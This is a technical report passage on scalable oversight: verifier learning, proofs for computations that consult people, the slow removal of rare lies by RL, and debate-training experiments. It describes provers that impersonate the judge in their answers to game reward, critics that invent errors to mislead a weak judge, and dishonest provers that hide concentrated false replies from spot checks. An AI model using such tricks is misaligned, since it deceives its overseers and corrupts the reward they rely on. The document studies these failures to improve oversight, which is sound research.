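A developer could instead train the judge. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives an algorithm that starts with a finite list of candidate judges and a set of examples. It keeps every candidate that agrees with the examples and accepts an argument only if all the remaining candidates accept it. If the list includes a perfect judge, the resulting judge never accepts a faulty argument on any problem, because the perfect judge is never removed and rejects every faulty argument. However,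 the resulting judge may also reject some correct arguments. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the list, which is manageable for 1,000 candidates but impractical for neural networks, because they have more possible settings than anyone could list.

Soundness is in doubt when the judges are human. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that classical theory models the judge as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, and that most work on verifying model outputs either uses checking only for training or assumes the checks are done correctly.

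### Proofs for computations that consult people

Many questions are partly formal and partly a matter of judgement. To decide whether a contract is acceptable, a program might split it into clauses, ask a lawyer about each and combine the replies. Complexity theorists would treat the lawyer as an oracle, whose workings are hidden. In 2025, UK AISI's alignment team argued that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it still works when the computation can consult any oracle. The classical single-prover proofs for polynomial-memory problems don't relativise, which is one reason to use a second model as a critic.

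In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and ask how much a single prover can do. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that a general single-prover solution is impossible. For example, if the result depends on every one of a million replies from an unpredictable oracle, the judge has to check them all.

The main protocol therefore applies to robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's replies are wrong. In the cryptographic version, the check has four steps.

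1. The prover records every query and reply, and sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the whole list, which prevents it from changing any entry later.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, run with these replies, produces the claimed result.
3. The judge picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The judge puts those queries to the real oracle and rejects the claim if any reply differs.

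Suppose the computation is robust to 1% of false replies. If more than 1% are false, 200 random checks miss all of them at most about 13% of the time. If fewer are false, the result is correct anyway. So 200 human judgements are enough to catch about 87% of false claims, even if the full computation uses a million, and 688 judgements catch 99.9%. These rates hold on every question, as long as the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give versions that work against provers with unlimited computing power, but the judge then needs more time and more rounds.

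Requiring robustness excludes some of the cases in which a lie would do the most harm. If one bad clause makes a contract unacceptable, a dishonest prover has to falsify only one reply. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, could make many tasks robust. But with 1,000 clauses and nine people per clause, the prover can hide a bad clause by falsifying five of the 9,000 replies. An 86% chance of catching at least one of those five takes about 3,600 checks, while asking one person about every clause takes only 1,000 questions. Redundancy protects the result much better against scattered human mistakes than against a prover that concentrates its false replies on one clause.

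An honest prover also has to predict people's replies. If its record matches in 99% of cases what the judge hears, it passes all 200 checks only about 13% of the time, about as often as a prover just over the 1% limit. A practical version would have to tolerate some mismatches and would need computations that are robust to them.

For computations that are not robust, Chen, Kalai and Xi have a protocol in which the judge makes a single query. It assumes that a low-degree polynomial describes the oracle, as in Lipton's method for the permanent. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so one comparison at a random point almost certainly exposes a false record. Any database can be written as a polynomial, but the judge must be able to evaluate it at points that match no actual entry, and computing those values takes access to the whole database. Nobody has such a polynomial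 for human judgement. Li and colleagues make the same point about classical proof methods in general, which would in effect require reading the code that implements a person's judgement.

Li and colleagues also compare the robust protocol with their own sensitivity protocol. A computation that tolerates a fraction $\theta$ of false replies has a sensitivity $\rho$ of at most about $1/\theta$, so robustness is a special case of their condition. Neither method covers everything the other does, because the single-prover proof needs the entire computation written out in advance, while a debate can split up a question as it goes.

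These proposals exist only as theorems so far. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether the protocols can run efficiently. They also want a model for tasks that people don't know how to do, where the judge has no description of the computation to check.

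## How slowly training removes a rare lie

Without a proof or a reliable check for each answer, a developer depends on training to make lies rarer. Lies become rarer quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because the training pressure against a lie weakens as the model tells it less often.

### The pressure on a lie

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, honestly or with one particular lie. It keeps a score $a$ for the lie and a score $b$ for the honest answer, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. The probability of the lie on this question, written $\ell(x)$ earlier, is

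$$p=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}.$$

If the honest answer earns $h$ on average and the lie earns $\Delta$ less, the expected reward is $V=h-p\Delta$. Policy gradient, the usual method of reinforcement learning for language models, changes each score in proportion to its effect on $V$. A small increase in $a$ raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial a}=-p(1-p)\Delta.$$

The gradient on $b$ has the same size and the opposite sign. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step therefore reduces the difference $a-b$ by $2\eta\,p(1-p)\Delta$. When $p$ is small, this change is small, and it also moves $p$ only in proportion to $p$ itself. So $p$ falls by about $2\eta\Delta p^2$ per step, which means that after $t$ steps

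$$\frac{1}{p}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{p_0}+2\eta\Delta t,$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. Halving $p$ means doubling $1/p$, and since $1/p$ grows at a constant rate, each halving takes about twice as long as the last.

Let $\Delta=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$. Reducing the probability of the lie from 10% to 5% takes about 116 steps, and the next three halvings take about 215, 414 and 814. The model needs about 950 steps to get from 10% to 1%, and another 9,050 to reach 0.1%.

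Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that the $1/t$ rate holds for any number of answers if training uses exact gradients. The reward lost after $t$ steps is at most a constant divided by $t$. For large $t$ it is also at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$ at any learning rate up to 1, so tuning the learning rate within that range cannot make the loss shrink faster than $1/t$.

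The constant depends heavily on where training starts. In one example, three answers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which could stand for an honest answer, a plausible lie and nonsense. A model that starts by giving them probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% is close to optimal after 100 steps. Swapping the first two probabilities makes the model drift towards the second-best answer, and it then takes more than 7,000 steps to escape.

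The factor $p(1-p)$ is just as small when the model nearly always lies. In the two-answer model, lowering the rate of lying from 99.9% to 90% takes the same 10,000 steps as lowering it from 10% to 0.1%. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that the gradient for a question vanishes when the model's answers to it all earn nearly the same reward, however poor that reward is. In tests on small classifiers with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not correct the answers to such questions in a reasonable time. The Adam optimiser did not help, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch and leaves each question's share of it unchanged. Supervised training on the right answers corrected the model quickly, but oversight games are for questions where nobody has the right answers.

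### Rare questions

If each kind of question has its own scores, the gradient for each kind is also multiplied by $\mu(x)$, how often that kind appears in training. A kind that makes up 1 question in 10,000 takes 10,000 times as many steps as it would if every question were of that kind. If questions about password code are that rare, reducing the rate of lies about password code from 10% to 0.1% would take about 100 million steps. If a kind of question never appears, its gradient is zero and training has no effect on the lie.

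Suppose a model starts by lying 10% of the time on every topic and trains for a million steps with the same $\Delta$ and $\eta$. It then lies in roughly 1 in 100,000 answers to routine questions, but it still lies about password code more than 5% of the time, even though no strategy is involved.

After long enough training, each kind of question loses an average reward of about

$$\mu(x)\,p\,\Delta\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2\eta t},$$

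whatever its frequency or reward gap. The training shortfall ends up spread evenly over the kinds of question, so the probability of a lie is highest on rare questions and on those where the judge is weak.

### Faster updates

Natural policy gradient removes the slowdown by correcting for how little a change in score affects a small probability. With exact gradients, each step lowers $a-b$ by $\eta\Delta$ whatever $p$ is, and so shrinks the odds of lying by the same factor. The table uses $\Delta=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$ again.

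| Fall in the probability of the lie | Policy gradient, steps | Policy gradient, question 1 in 10,000, steps | Natural policy gradient, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 950 | 9.5 million | 48 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 9,050 | 90 million | 46 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 90,000 | 900 million | 46 |

This advantage depends on exact gradients, but in practice a model learns from its own sampled answers. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that natural policy gradient can then settle permanently on a wrong answer. The method divides the sampled answer's reward by that answer's probability, multiplies by the learning rate, and adds the result to the answer's score. Since all rewards in the paper's analysis are positive, any sampled answer becomes more likely. Suppose honesty earns 1, a lie earns 0.5, both start at 50%, and the learning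 rate is 1. If the first three sampled answers are lies, which happens about 31% of the time, the probability of lying rises to 91%.

They also prove that any method that learns only from its own samples faces this trade-off. It either reaches the best answer with certainty but no faster than $1/t$, or it goes faster and sometimes fails. The proof assumes noiseless rewards, but a human judge's rewards are noisy. Researchers often interpret PPO, a widely used training algorithm, as a form of natural policy gradient, so the table's slow columns may be too pessimistic for some real training runs.

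Ordinary policy gradient is more reliable with sampled answers. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows that the total reward lost over $n$ steps grows only like $\log n$, as it would if the loss at step $t$ were $1/t$. The proof needs a learning rate that is small compared with the reward gap $\Delta$. With two answers, the largest learning rate the proof allows is proportional to $\Delta$, so a debate with a gap of 1/1,024 would need a learning rate about 500 times smaller than one with a gap of 0.5.

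### Lies that never come up

A sampled answer affects training through the difference between its reward and the average reward. When the AI rarely lies on a question, an honest answer earns almost the average, so it changes almost nothing. In the two-answer model, where the AI lies with probability $p$, the episodes in which it lies supply a fraction $1-p$ of the expected pressure against lying. If $p$ is one in a million, honest episodes supply a millionth of the pressure. Honest episodes supply none if training estimates the average from a batch of equally rewarded honest answers.

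If a model has a one in a million chance of telling a particular lie in each episode, the chance that the lie never appears in 100,000 training episodes is $(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}$, or about 90%. In that case training never penalises it. A developer would need about 3 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A model that lies 1% of the time about password code, which comes up once in 10,000 questions, also lies about once in a million questions and is just as hard to catch.

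Each caught lie also reduces lying only slightly. With $\Delta=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, it lowers the odds of lying by about 10%, so a tenfold reduction takes about 23 caught lies at any starting level. Those 23 lies occur over about 9,000 episodes when the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and over about 90 million when it falls from one in a million to one in ten million.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, observed this stall in a small language model. They trained it on one prompt with answers of at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so they could calculate the exact probability of a listed bad word. Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly at first but barely reduced it after that.

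Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to train a second model to produce low-reward answers, then lower the first model's probability of giving them. The bad words became much rarer, while the average reward was almost the same as under standard training. The method gave a better trade-off in two larger tests, but those models had only about 135 million and 1 billion parameters. It searches for answers that score badly, so it cannot find a lie that the judge accepts. The second model is in effect trained to be harmful, and the researchers warn about what could happen if someone stole or leaked it.

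Training can also fail to teach honesty when a model rarely or never samples an honest answer. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that never produced a target quotation before training never produced it during training either, so they received no reward to learn from. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles in groups of attempts. When the right action was rare, a run had a 50% chance of learning it if the expected number of groups in which it won was about 35. By that measure, a model that answers a question honestly once in 10,000 attempts would need about 44,000 groups of eight attempts to have a 50% chance of learning to answer honestly. Whether the figure of 35 carries over from puzzles to debates is unknown.

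### Penalties that keep some lying

So far, more training always reduces lying, however slowly. Many training runs add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to keep the text fluent and limit reward hacking. This penalty leaves some lying in the optimum itself. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty (it stood for a share of questions earlier). With two answers, training then maximises

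$$h-p\Delta-\beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

The odds of lying are the starting odds times $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the general form, in which the best policy is the starting model reweighted by an exponential of the reward.

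With a starting probability of 10%, a gap of 0.5 and $\beta=0.1$, the odds of lying fall from 1/9 to about 0.00075, so the optimal policy lies about 0.075% of the time. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared weights of 0.04, the original default of the training algorithm GRPO, and 0.001. The next table uses both.

| Reward gap ($\Delta$) | Lying at the optimum, $\beta=0.04$ | Lying at the optimum, $\beta=0.001$ |
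|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in 2.4 million | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | practically zero |
| 1/1,024 | 9.8% | 4.0% |

The last row matches a single run of the sensitivity protocol with $\rho=4$ and five levels, where even a light penalty preserves much of the lying. A question's frequency multiplies the reward and the penalty alike, so it does not appear in the formula and affects only how long training takes to reach the floor.

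The formula assumes that every lie earns the same reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse rewards that vary, and point out that a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh a low average. Suppose a model lies 10% of the time before training, and 1% of those lies use a wording that earns 1, while the rest earn 0. Honesty always earns 0.8. With $\beta=0.04$, the optimal policy lies about 14% of the time, almost always with the successful wording, although the average lie earned only 0.01 before training.

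If the judge prefers the lie, the exponential factor increases lying. A gap of $-0.1$ with $\beta=0.04$ raises the rate of lying from 10% to about 58%, but would raise a rate of one in a million to only about 12 in a million. Shapira and colleagues find the same $p(1-p)$ factor when training increases a behaviour, so a model that hardly ever shows a bad behaviour is also slow to show it more often.

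Developers can lower the floor by repeatedly replacing the starting model with the latest trained one. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), doing this for $k$ rounds has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. Dropping the penalty removes the floor but not the $1/t$ slowdown. *iGRPO* (2026) found little difference in reasoning scores for penalty weights from 0 to 0.001 and chose 0.

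An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its answers random, also prevents training from removing the lie completely. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the odds of lying at the optimum are $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$ regardless of the starting model. For $\Delta=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, that is about 0.7%. Mei and colleagues (2020) prove that training with this bonus approaches its optimum exponentially fast. They suggest removing the bonus partway through, which brings back the $1/t$ rate for the final stage.

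### Shared weights

The biggest omission in these models is weight sharing. They keep separate scores for each question, but a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so penalizing a common lie can also affect one that training never samples.

Suppose the log-odds of lying on a topic are the sum of a shared score and a topic-specific score, and training changes both at the same rate. The model starts out lying 10% of the time on every topic, and training on common questions lowers the rate on those topics to 0.1%. The shared score accounts for half of the change in log-odds, so the rate of lying about password code falls to about 1% even if training never includes a question about it. If the model instead handles password code entirely separately, the rate stays at 10%. It could rise if the model learns that honesty is rewarded only on the topics that training covers.

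Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' experiment suggests that small models share a lot across problems, because each run learned the rare action on all problems or on none. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that the $1/t$ rate can still hold when answers share features, but its constant factor may be enormous.

Debates also last several rounds, while the model above covers a single choice. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs multi-step problems on which these methods take exponentially long, even with exact gradients. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that debates resemble them. The reward gap may also change during training. If the critic loses reward for each check, lying can stay at the inspection game's equilibrium rate however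 long training lasts.

### Predictions for experiments

These accounts predict different results if researchers follow the probability of one lie through a long training run.

| Account | Probability of the lie as training continues | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak gradients, separate scores | Halves each time the topic's number of training questions doubles | Train on topics at different frequencies and check whether rare ones lag in proportion |
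| Natural policy gradient | Falls by a constant factor per step, but some runs settle on the lie | Repeat the run with different random seeds |
| Missing samples | Stays flat once the lie is too rare to come up | Add planted lies and check whether the decline resumes |
| KL penalty | Levels off at a rate set by $\Delta/\beta$ | Lower $\beta$ and check whether the level drops |
| Shared weights | Falls even on topics left out of training | Leave out a topic and measure lying on it |

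More than one mechanism can operate in the same run. A flat curve is consistent with both missing samples and a KL penalty, and only the last column distinguishes between them.

Counting sampled lies is too crude to measure probabilities this small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the probability of a specific output directly from the model in a single pass. For a lie, this gives only a lower limit, because the model could tell the same lie in other words.

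## Experiments that train debaters and provers against a judge

So far the critic has stayed fixed while the prover learned. In an oversight game, both players usually learn at once, so each player's best reply keeps changing and training may not settle near an equilibrium.

### From low regret to approximate equilibrium

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how to keep a player's regret low in games where a move can be any piece of text. Regret is the extra reward the player would have earned over a series of rounds by always using the single policy that does best in hindsight against everything the opponent did.

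Low regret for both players produces an approximate equilibrium. Suppose they play $T$ rounds, changing their policies as they learn, and the prover's average reward is $\bar u$. Write $\bar\pi_A$ for the policy that picks one of the prover's $T$ versions at random for each debate, and $\bar\pi_B$ for the critic's equivalent. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the players' total regrets, the definition gives

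$$\max_{\pi}U(\pi,\bar\pi_B)=\bar u+\frac{R_A}{T},\qquad \min_{\pi}U(\bar\pi_A,\pi)=\bar u-\frac{R_B}{T}.$$

The reward when the two average policies meet, $U(\bar\pi_A,\bar\pi_B)$, lies between these values. Its distance from the first is the prover's shortfall and its distance from the second is the critic's, so the two shortfalls add up to $(R_A+R_B)/T$. The bound for two imperfect players then becomes

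$$\gamma\;\le\;\frac{R_A+R_B}{T\,\Delta}.$$

With 1,000 rounds, a regret of 10 for each player and a gap of 0.5, the average prover lies on at most 4% of questions.

The guarantee covers only the prover's average over all training rounds. A prover that is honest for 960 rounds and lies about everything in the last 40 also has an average lying rate of 4%, but a developer who keeps the final version deploys a model that always lies. To use the guarantee, the developer would have to store all 1,000 versions and draw one at random for each question.

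Getting regret this low takes many rounds of play. The method that Chen and colleagues build on adds random noise to the past score of every strategy and plays the one with the highest total. Finding that strategy requires an oracle, which a strong AI model might approximate. Total regret then grows like $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ over $T$ rounds, where $N$ is the number of strategies. Hazan (2023), one of Chen's co-authors, puts $N$ for a debate at $2^{1000}$ or more in the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*. An average regret of 0.01 would then take about 7 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Without the noise, no efficient method achieves low regret in general.

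Hazan said that the algorithm was not yet practical, and the accompanying experiment did not train any models. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the researchers added noise to the scores that debaters saw and sampled the debaters' words at random. This was one of three noisy variants, and the improvement was barely significant ($p=0.045$, one-tailed).

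*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains why regret is also a better target for a critic than worst-case loss. In the worst case, the prover is always right and the critic loses every round whatever it does, so all critics have the same worst-case loss, even one that never checks anything. Regret compares the critic with the best reply to the prover it actually faced. In the paper's example, debate makes many mistakes when players optimise worst-case loss and few when they optimise regret.

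### Early training experiments

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The team used a variant of direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two sampled outputs. They mainly compared debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. In earlier work, the judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so they trained a better-calibrated judge. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers, they fine-tuned Llama models, and debate was the only protocol in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

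The experiment doesn't give a dishonesty rate, because training assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time. A debater trained this way may learn to argue well, but it doesn't learn whether to lie because it never chooses which answer to defend.

In 2024, Kirchner and co-authors at OpenAI trained provers on school-level maths against a smaller judge, using rewards to steer them towards right or wrong answers. A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the judge accepted, and a deceptive one for wrong solutions that the judge accepted. They also trained the judge on both kinds of solution. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the judge became harder to fool. In the same year, Wen and co-authors showed that training on ordinary human feedback, with no opponent to expose errors, can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

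### Debate against a fixed, weaker judge

The strongest evidence on debate training comes from Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind. One policy model played both prover and critic on a private set of competition-style maths problems, and the weaker judge never changed. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in one run that rewarded correct answers directly. In the standard debate, the prover wrote a solution, the critic replied within a limit of 50 to 150 words, and the judge voted on whether the final answer was right.

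| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out questions | Wrong answers at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 22.7% |

Debate closed about 45% of the distance between the judge alone and the answer key. The size of the improvement is less certain than the published 99.87% probability that debate is better suggests. Kenton and colleagues note that attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, which makes their statistics overconfident. They also ran the answer-key version only once.

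The two methods differed more after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues found that the prover had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90% of answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

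Debate needed a word limit on the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. If the critic always wins, the prover earns nothing for any answer, right or wrong, so the reward gap is zero. Even with the limit, the critic did not stay honest. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and sometimes quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

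In one test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the prover to give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, once writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Training under the ordinary reward brought its accuracy back to about the same peak as before, and by the end its behaviour looked like that of a prover without the instruction. But when the researchers weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge believed it. The dishonesty rate $\gamma$ counts only the prover's answers, so it does not include these lies.

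Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild stress test. A model instructed to lie is presumably still able and inclined to answer well without the instruction, whereas a tendency to lie learned in training might be harder to remove.

In another run, which used only a fifth of the training problems, the judge-only prover's rewards carried over to new questions better than those of the prover trained on the answer key, which overfitted. Kenton and colleagues infer that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving maths, and warn that a few exploitable questions might have an outsized effect. Because the same weights are used for every question, a trick learned on some questions can spread to rare ones, just as honesty can.

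### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with critics that did not learn were no better than the judge alone, and conclude that training the critic is essential. The research group Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from a stronger critic in its 2026 work on best-of-$N$ selection, a substitute for training in which a model produces many outputs and the judge's scores determine which ones count.

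For each of 28 questions, the group drew 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. Favouring the solutions with the highest scores simulates a better-trained prover, and favouring the critiques that lower those scores most simulates a better-trained critic. On programming questions without a critic, stronger selection of solutions raised the prover's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the best of ten critiques changed accuracy by no more than the margin of error.

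The two findings may be compatible. Selection picks separately for each question from outputs the model already produces, so it cannot develop a trick that works everywhere, such as impersonating the judge, and use it in every answer, as reinforcement learning did. An ordinary critic might be enough against mild pressure but fail against a long training run. Arcadia Alignment also says its samples were too small to detect modest gains from a better critic.

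Unlike Kenton and colleagues, the group broke its results down by question. Accuracy rose with a stronger critic on five of ten programming questions, and on those the critic was just able to work out a counterexample. On another question, where even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, selecting stronger critiques lowered accuracy.

A small difference between two critiques can determine whether a wrong answer is rewarded. In one example, a program used the incorrect formula $NM(NM+N-1)$ for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with $N$ branches of length $M$. Two critiques tested it on two branches of length 1, where the formula gives 6. The first critique also calculated 6, so it had no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The second calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge gave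 the program no chance. The correct value is 5 (one step to reach the first end, then four on average to reach the other), so both critiques contained a mistake.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reaches a matching conclusion without training any debaters. Debate improves the judge's reward labels only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

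### Prover-estimator debate in practice

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first experiment to train models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which the critic assigns probabilities to sub-claims. The prover and critic started as copies of a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and each debate was about a claim that a given option was the right answer to a QuALITY question. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 took the place of the human judge and voted several times on the last sub-claim.

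Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In every iteration, the critic adjusted its probabilities to match the judge models' verdicts, under a penalty based on Brier's rule. The prover learned only every fifth iteration, by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so it had about 20 updates.

Neither player clearly improved. The critic's accuracy wavered around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, which means its behaviour hardly changed. Larger versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the 8-billion run took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the critic's estimates stayed close to 50%.

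Guan and Hou's measurements do not show that training reached an equilibrium, though they describe the outcome as convergence to degenerate strategies that exploit the critic, or collapse into uninformative equilibria. The prover barely moved from its starting point, so it had not converged on anything, and they note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They did not test whether either player could gain by switching to another policy, which is necessary to establish an approximate equilibrium. They also do not report how often the trained prover's final answers were wrong.

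The run also departed from the theory in other ways. The theorem assumes that the argument is stable and that the prover knows the answers to its own sub-claims, and incoherent sub-claims meet neither condition. The critic learned from the judge models' labels on sub-claims, while in the original protocol it learns from the debate's own rewards. Guan and Hou say their results do not refute the protocol. They call the failures structural and not simply a matter of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. Only larger runs could distinguish between the two explanations.

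Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that a developer can read off whether training has succeeded from the prover's expected reward. The argument behind the $2\alpha/\Delta$ bound shows when this works. If the prover's reward is $U$, an honest prover can secure $v$, and the critic's shortfall is $\alpha_B$, then

$$\gamma\;\le\;\frac{v-U+\alpha_B}{\Delta}.$$

The limit no longer depends on the prover's own shortfall, which is an advantage because $U$ is easy to measure. In this protocol $v$ is about equal to $\Delta$, so a reward near zero gives a limit of about 100%, which provides no assurance. Although Guan and Hou's rewards differ in detail from the theoretical ones, this matches what their debates looked like. A high reward is harder to interpret, because if the critic is poor, $\alpha_B$ is large and a dishonest prover can earn a high reward too.

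### Judge accuracy and wrong answers

The simplest version of the theory puts the limit on lying at $\alpha/(2p-1)$, which falls as judge accuracy $p$ rises. As expected, wrong answers in Kenton and colleagues' main table are rarest with the answer key, more common with debate and most common with the judge alone. They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Debate was then less robust, but adding a rebuttal by the prover brought accuracy almost back to its level with the ordinary judge. These comparisons support the formula's prediction that lying falls as judge accuracy rises, but there are too few of them to test the formula's shape.

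The formula treats $p$ as a property of the judge, whereas in these experiments it changed during training. Kenton and colleagues track it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. It is closely related to the reward gap. If the judge accepts a share $p_A$ of correct answers and rejects a share $p_B$ of wrong ones, then

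$$\text{MCC}=(p_A+p_B-1)\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{q\,(1-q)}},$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that are correct and $q$ the share that the judge accepts. The first factor is the gap for a prover that wins when the judge accepts its answer. A stable MCC under debate is therefore evidence that the gap stayed open, and the decline with the judge alone is evidence that it was closing.

The match is not exact, because $\Delta$ compares an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, while the MCC compares correct answers, mostly to easy questions, with wrong answers, mostly to hard ones. A judge that simply accepted answers to easy questions would have a positive MCC even if it did not penalise lying.

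Judge accuracy can also fall while the prover improves. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent research with a similar design, easier maths problems and a Qwen3-30B model, in which the prover became more accurate even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Suppose that 80% of a prover's answers are correct, and a judge swayed by such objections accepts 20% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are right only 35% of the time, so $2p-1$ is negative. But the actual gap between the two acceptance rates is $0.20-0.05=0.15$, so the prover still does better by being right.

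*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some realistic values of $p$. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, without any training, debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. The last column applies the bound for a fixed critic with $\alpha=0.01$.

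| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | Gap after ($2p-1$) | Limit on lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.15 | 6.6% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.31 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.81 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.58 | 1.7% |

Before the debate, people favoured the false statement on average, so a prover that sought their approval would have received more of it by lying. After the debate, they favoured the true statement on average. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate after the debate, although that drop could be due to chance ($p=0.068$).

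The limits in the table are optimistic because they are based on average accuracy and on debaters that had not trained against these judges. Training can teach a model to exploit a judge's weaknesses, as the impersonation in Kenton and colleagues' baseline shows.

### The shortfall nobody measured

None of these experiments measured the training shortfall $\alpha$. Kenton and colleagues came closest. They matched each version of the prover against critics from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later, and did the same for each version of the critic against provers. Both players improved at first. After about 40% of the run, neither consistently beat its recent versions, and there was no clear sign of cycling. Arnesen, Rein and Michael similarly measured skill as a win rate against other checkpoints.

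Such comparisons with neighbouring versions give only a lower limit on the shortfall. Another of Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggests that this critic may have had room to improve. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward came from the answer key, but progressed only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Because that experiment used a different reward from the debate, it does not measure the critic's shortfall either. Buhl and colleagues' check, which trains one player against a frozen opponent, would give a closer estimate.

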